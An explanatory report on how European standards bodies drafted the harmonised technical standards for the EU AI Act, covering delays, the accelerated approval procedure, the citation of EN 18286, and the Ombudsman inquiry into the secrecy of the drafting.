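National experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024 and had until 10 December to comment. The national standards bodies sent more than 2,000 comments on the first draft, and by February 2025 WG 4 was holding weekly meetings to resolve them, as ETUC reported. Some subjects were much further along than others, so the group split the standard in two. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered the less advanced subjects, accuracy and robustness. This meant that a nearly finished text on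 logging did not have to wait for agreement on how to specify accuracy.

The division did not last. In March 2026 ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the Serbian standards body, listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. The two later became separate parts, with logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2, human oversight as Part 3 and accuracy as Part 4. Work on the accuracy part formally began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. None of the four titles mentions robustness, so it is unclear where the framework will address Article 15(4). WG 3's work on robustness testing with the international committee may fill part of the gap, but it covers only neural networks.

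The framework's logging part turns a short article into engineering requirements. The May 2026 draft in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An event can be a change in the input data, the system's accuracy or its security status. It can also be an expected change that doesn't happen, such as a missing sensor reading.

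The provider decides which events to log based on the logs' purpose. They should help to reveal dangerous situations and major modifications, and allow both the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The requirements become stricter as the possible harm becomes more serious. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A hospital might discover only years later that a diagnostic system had missed a group of tumours, so keeping logs for only six months would not be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must also cover, among other things, the reference database and the people who reviewed the results.

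The transparency part supports Article 13, on what providers must tell deployers, and the oversight part supports Article 14. The oversight part has to deal with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A recruiter who has to approve a hiring tool's decisions, for example, may never disagree with it. Putting a person in the process does not by itself satisfy the Act. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, contributed documents on human oversight to JTC 21 in 2024.

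### Fundamental rights in a technical standard

Harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission whether it was risky to leave fundamental rights to private stakeholders. It had identified 143 participants in JTC 21, more than half of them from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

Rights such as privacy are also harder to write into a technical standard than physical hazards, such as a machine surface hot enough to burn someone, which a laboratory can measure. Whether an interference with privacy is justified depends on its purpose, the alternatives and the people affected, and courts normally decide this after the event. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, held a webinar on this problem with the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights in April 2025. According to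 ETUC, the speakers discussed how hard it was to translate principles such as privacy and non-discrimination into technical standards, and called for continuous risk assessment and flexible standards.

The European Commission conceded that the task was new and that most participants still came from industry. But it counted more than 200 registered experts and replied that far more rights specialists and civil society groups were taking part than in other product safety work. Its own officials were also unusually involved, and the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament all had ways to stop a poor standard. In April 2025, JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group co-hosted a workshop where the editors of the risk management standard presented its structure to civil society groups.

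The May 2026 risk draft treats an interference with a right as harm even if the person loses nothing and never finds out, as with secret surveillance. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a privacy problem just because nobody complained or lost money. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit.

That improves on a purely commercial risk assessment but only partly answers the objection. Informative annexes, which contain no binding requirements, hold both the advice on which interferences a provider may accept and the quality management draft's advice on consulting people about their rights. The standards can make a provider look for violations and justify its decisions in writing, but the provider cannot reliably determine from them whether a court would agree. The provider also makes the first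 judgment, and it has money at stake.

### Why the drafts were late

The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to draft the standards. By early 2025 JTC 21 had sent the Commission six working drafts, covering trustworthiness, risk, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and quality management. In February about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They applied the same checklist they would later use to decide whether to cite the standards in the Official Journal.

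The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Fitting the standards together was hard because each group was changing its text while other groups were referring to it. Some mismatches remained more than a year later. The risk draft of May 2026 cites Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the Part 1 that went out the same month covers only logging. The logging draft also uses the risk draft's definition of "hazard" but adds a different note on when a cyber threat counts as one.

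Handling comments took up much of 2025. According to ETUC, the committee draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100. Including the earlier comments on trustworthiness, the total for the three documents was over 4,400. The catalogue of risks that WG 2 set aside was originally an annex to the risk management standard. Forecast dates also kept slipping. In its June newsletter, ETUC expected the cybersecurity draft to go out for public enquiry in July, but in September the draft was still due "shortly".

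The secretariat gave its own explanation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides dated 23 September for a Council working party. It said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that building consensus among so many interests took time, and that interest in the work had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. The wider participation that civil society wanted therefore probably slowed the work, which is awkward for critics and supporters alike. JTC 21's decision to write its own risk and trustworthiness standards must also have added to the work, though the slides do not list it.

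To speed up the work, CEN, CENELEC and the secretariat shortened administrative steps and assigned more resources. They also asked national bodies to support new experts and to send only good comments that reflected a national consensus.

The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the legal deadline in the Commission's decision, so this was probably a working target. The high-risk requirements were then due to apply that same month. The secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which would have left providers almost no time to use them before they had to comply.

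## Faster approval, the first cited standard and the transparency inquiry, October 2025 to December 2026

In autumn 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC acted to speed up JTC 21's work. On 30 September they postponed all new projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request. ETUC reported in November that a working group would have to finish dealing with the Enquiry comments on its requested standards before starting anything else. Two weeks after that first decision, the Boards also changed how JTC 21 would write and approve the requested standards.

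### The October 2025 decision

At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the group's members would be experts already active in the committee. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before Enquiry. The Boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry was positive. They wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

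CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts. The quality management standard was probably not among them, because WG 2 agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October, the day the Boards' meeting began. The six were most likely the drafts on risk management, conformity assessment, cybersecurity, datasets, bias and trustworthiness. CEN-CENELEC also did not name the drafting group's members, so it is unclear whether they included any convenors. ETUC wrote of several small groups rather than one, which may be more plausible for drafts from four working groups.

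The decision moved the last stage of drafting from each working group to a smaller group, leaving the working group able only to comment. For example, if WG 3 had agreed to require a particular test for bias and the drafters replaced it with a looser one, WG 3 could object. CEN-CENELEC did not explain whether WG 3 could restore its own wording, or what its convenor should do if most of the experts disagreed with the new text.

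CEN's ordinary rules already allow a committee to skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry if it makes no technical changes. The bigger change was in how JTC 21 would handle comments. If it skipped the vote, it would address the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. A national body that voted yes but pointed out a mistake could therefore see the mistake published. This gives national bodies with serious comments a reason to vote against drafts they broadly support.

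ETUC reported that some working group experts raised concerns about the Boards' decisions, but it did not describe those concerns. In response, JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders, which gave the convenors at least some say in how the decisions were carried out. JTC 21 presented a new calendar to about 200 participants at its plenary in Copenhagen in November. According to ETUC, the calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, which suggests that the committee intended to resolve at least some of them in the current version.

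CEN-CENELEC defended the decision as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the "Annex III" organisations, which represent small companies, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standard-setting. It also pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that Enquiry would remain open to everyone, though under the same decision the comments might not change the published text. Still, the ordinary procedure would probably have left providers without any finished standard by August 2026.

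The European Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, and its representatives supported the decision in Copenhagen. Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that can replace harmonised standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

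The Commission also confirmed in Copenhagen that it would assess every requested standard before Enquiry. An early check makes sense if the text may not change afterwards, but it gives the Commission more influence over the drafts. WG 5 was already rewriting its cybersecurity standard that December because of a Commission review.

### EN 18286: a year from agreement to citation

The Enquiry on the quality management standard opened on 30 October 2025, 16 days after WG 2 agreed on the text, although editing and translation normally take 13 weeks. National bodies had until 22 January 2026 to comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June and published it in July. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after WG 2 agreed on the text.

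It is not clear whether the national bodies held a Formal Vote. The ballot takes eight weeks, so the five months between the end of Enquiry and approval left enough time for one. JTC 21 may also have revised the text, since ETUC's description of the scope during the Enquiry included "improvement" and StandICT.eu's later description does not. If the change was technical, the ordinary rules would have required a Formal Vote. But this is weak evidence, because either description could be a loose paraphrase.

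A provider that follows EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for quality management under Article 17. The Commission can exclude parts of a standard from the presumption, so the provider should check the citation decision for restrictions. It must still show by other means that the AI system itself meets requirements such as those on human oversight and cybersecurity.

### The other drafts

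Most of the other drafts have fallen behind the Copenhagen calendar. The table compares the plans ETUC reported in December 2025 with the latest dated evidence, much of it from the Luxembourg data sheet of July 2026.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December | Draft of May 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Draft of May 2026 |
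| Transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3) | Enquiry from 23 January 2026, in one document with logging | Separate drafts by July 2026 |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | Enquiry from 11 February 2026, in one document with robustness | Project formally began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Resolve comments by the end of January 2026 | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | Working drafts around the turn of the year | Drafts in July 2026 |
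| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Enquiry by February 2026 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281 and 18288) | Consultation until 17 December | Working drafts in December 2025 |
| Language processing (ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282) | Consultation until 12 December | Committee drafts in December 2025 |
| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 | In Enquiry in December 2025 |
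| Robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029-3) | International ballot | In ballot in December 2025 |
| Overview report (prCEN/CLC/TR 18347) | Enquiry in early 2026 | Draft in July 2026 |

The May 2026 drafts on risk and logging were probably the Enquiry versions, since standards shops do not normally sell working drafts. If so, the logging standard reached Enquiry about four months late. The accuracy standard's late start may be partly administrative, because JTC 21 had split the framework into new parts. Even so, that standard is very unlikely to meet the Technical Boards' target of late 2026.

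### New dates for the high-risk requirements

On 19 November 2025, during the Copenhagen plenary, the Commission proposed to apply the high-risk requirements only once harmonised standards and other support tools were available. This would have protected providers from late standards, but it would also have given private committees much influence over when a public law took effect. A convenor who held back a draft for three more months of talks might have helped postpone the whole industry's obligations.

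Lawmakers chose the fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 instead. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), only weeks before the original date in August.

The amendment mainly gave the working groups more time. ETUC had not expected the Commission's proposal to affect the groups' work significantly. The extra time is running out for drafts still at an early stage. EN 18286 took about 50 weeks from the start of Enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter Enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, which would leave providers no time to adapt before the deadline. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, well before either of the new dates.

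The rules for all European standards may also change. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one.

### The dispute over secrecy

Outsiders can read little about how the working groups reach their decisions, and Corporate Europe Observatory has tried to change this since late 2024. In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group argued that technology companies were writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. By its count, 55% of the 143 participants it had identified, or about 79, came from companies or consultancies. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) brought the figure to a wider audience through Euronews.

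The Commission's higher total showed that the group's count was incomplete. JTC 21's membership list is confidential and shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so the group must have identified employers in some other way. The true share of business would be lower than 55% if the missing experts were mostly academics and officials, or higher if they were mostly company staff.

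By contrast, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the Inclusiveness Task Group's survey. The figures may differ partly because of how experts were categorised. A self-employed consultant could count as independent in the survey but as business in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the survey. CEN-CENELEC keeps the results on its internal platform, so the public cannot check them.

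On 12 May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of WG 2. It complained to the Ombudsman in July, before it had an answer. In August the Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other statements. The European Commission (2025) had explained in January that minutes listing those present go onto CEN-CENELEC's platform after each meeting. It later told the Ombudsman that several of its officials had access to JTC 21's folders there. Those officials could probably read WG 2's minutes. It is unclear whether the Commission therefore "held" the minutes in the legal sense, and Corporate Europe Observatory did not request the internal review that might have settled the question.

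The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that asked the Commission 13 questions. Anjinho noted that the AI standards involve discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor these organisations' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

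In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had "several key responsibilities", including monitoring the work and reviewing the finished standards, but it defended the confidentiality of the drafting. It argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which holds the rights to use the experts' contributions and whose members sell the finished standards. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the 2024 ruling requiring public access to harmonised standards therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. Anyone who wants to influence a standard can comment during Enquiry or apply to take part through a national standards body.

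Confidentiality may also help the discussions. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said something outside the official minutes without that person's consent. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a proposed test doesn't work if the remark won't be publicly linked to their employer.

These arguments are stronger for draft texts than for affiliations. A list of employers contains no draft text to copy, and experts could agree to appear on it when they join. The Commission objected to applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude the AI companies whose expertise JTC 21 needs. That is a good reason for allowing people with commercial interests to take part, but a weak one for keeping those interests secret. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's requests was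 only that consultants disclose their clients.

Enquiry is also a poor substitute for the minutes, because the drafters have made most of the important choices by then and commenters see only the result. Minutes might show which alternatives a group rejected, who opposed the compromise and why the convenor thought the group had reached consensus. The Commission's legal argument was not settled either. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

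The Commission had a better case on participation. All four Annex III organisations follow JTC 21's work, although the environmental one, ECOS, does so mostly from a distance. The EU pays each of them between about €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for work on standards in all fields. The Commission also said that Small Business Standards held the convenorship of WG 2. It did not name the convenor, but its statement is consistent with Emilia Tantar, who had represented the association since 2022, still being in the post in February 2026.

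Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and that it reviewed the standards meaningfully before approving them. She also noted its efforts to involve civil society, but encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to get the standards organisations to open up their procedures. The summary of the decision mentions "a series of suggestions" for this but doesn't list them.

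The suggestions do not oblige CEN-CENELEC to publish anything. Under the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in October 2026, so the Commission must disclose the standard on request but need not disclose the minutes of the WG 2 meetings where experts negotiated the text.
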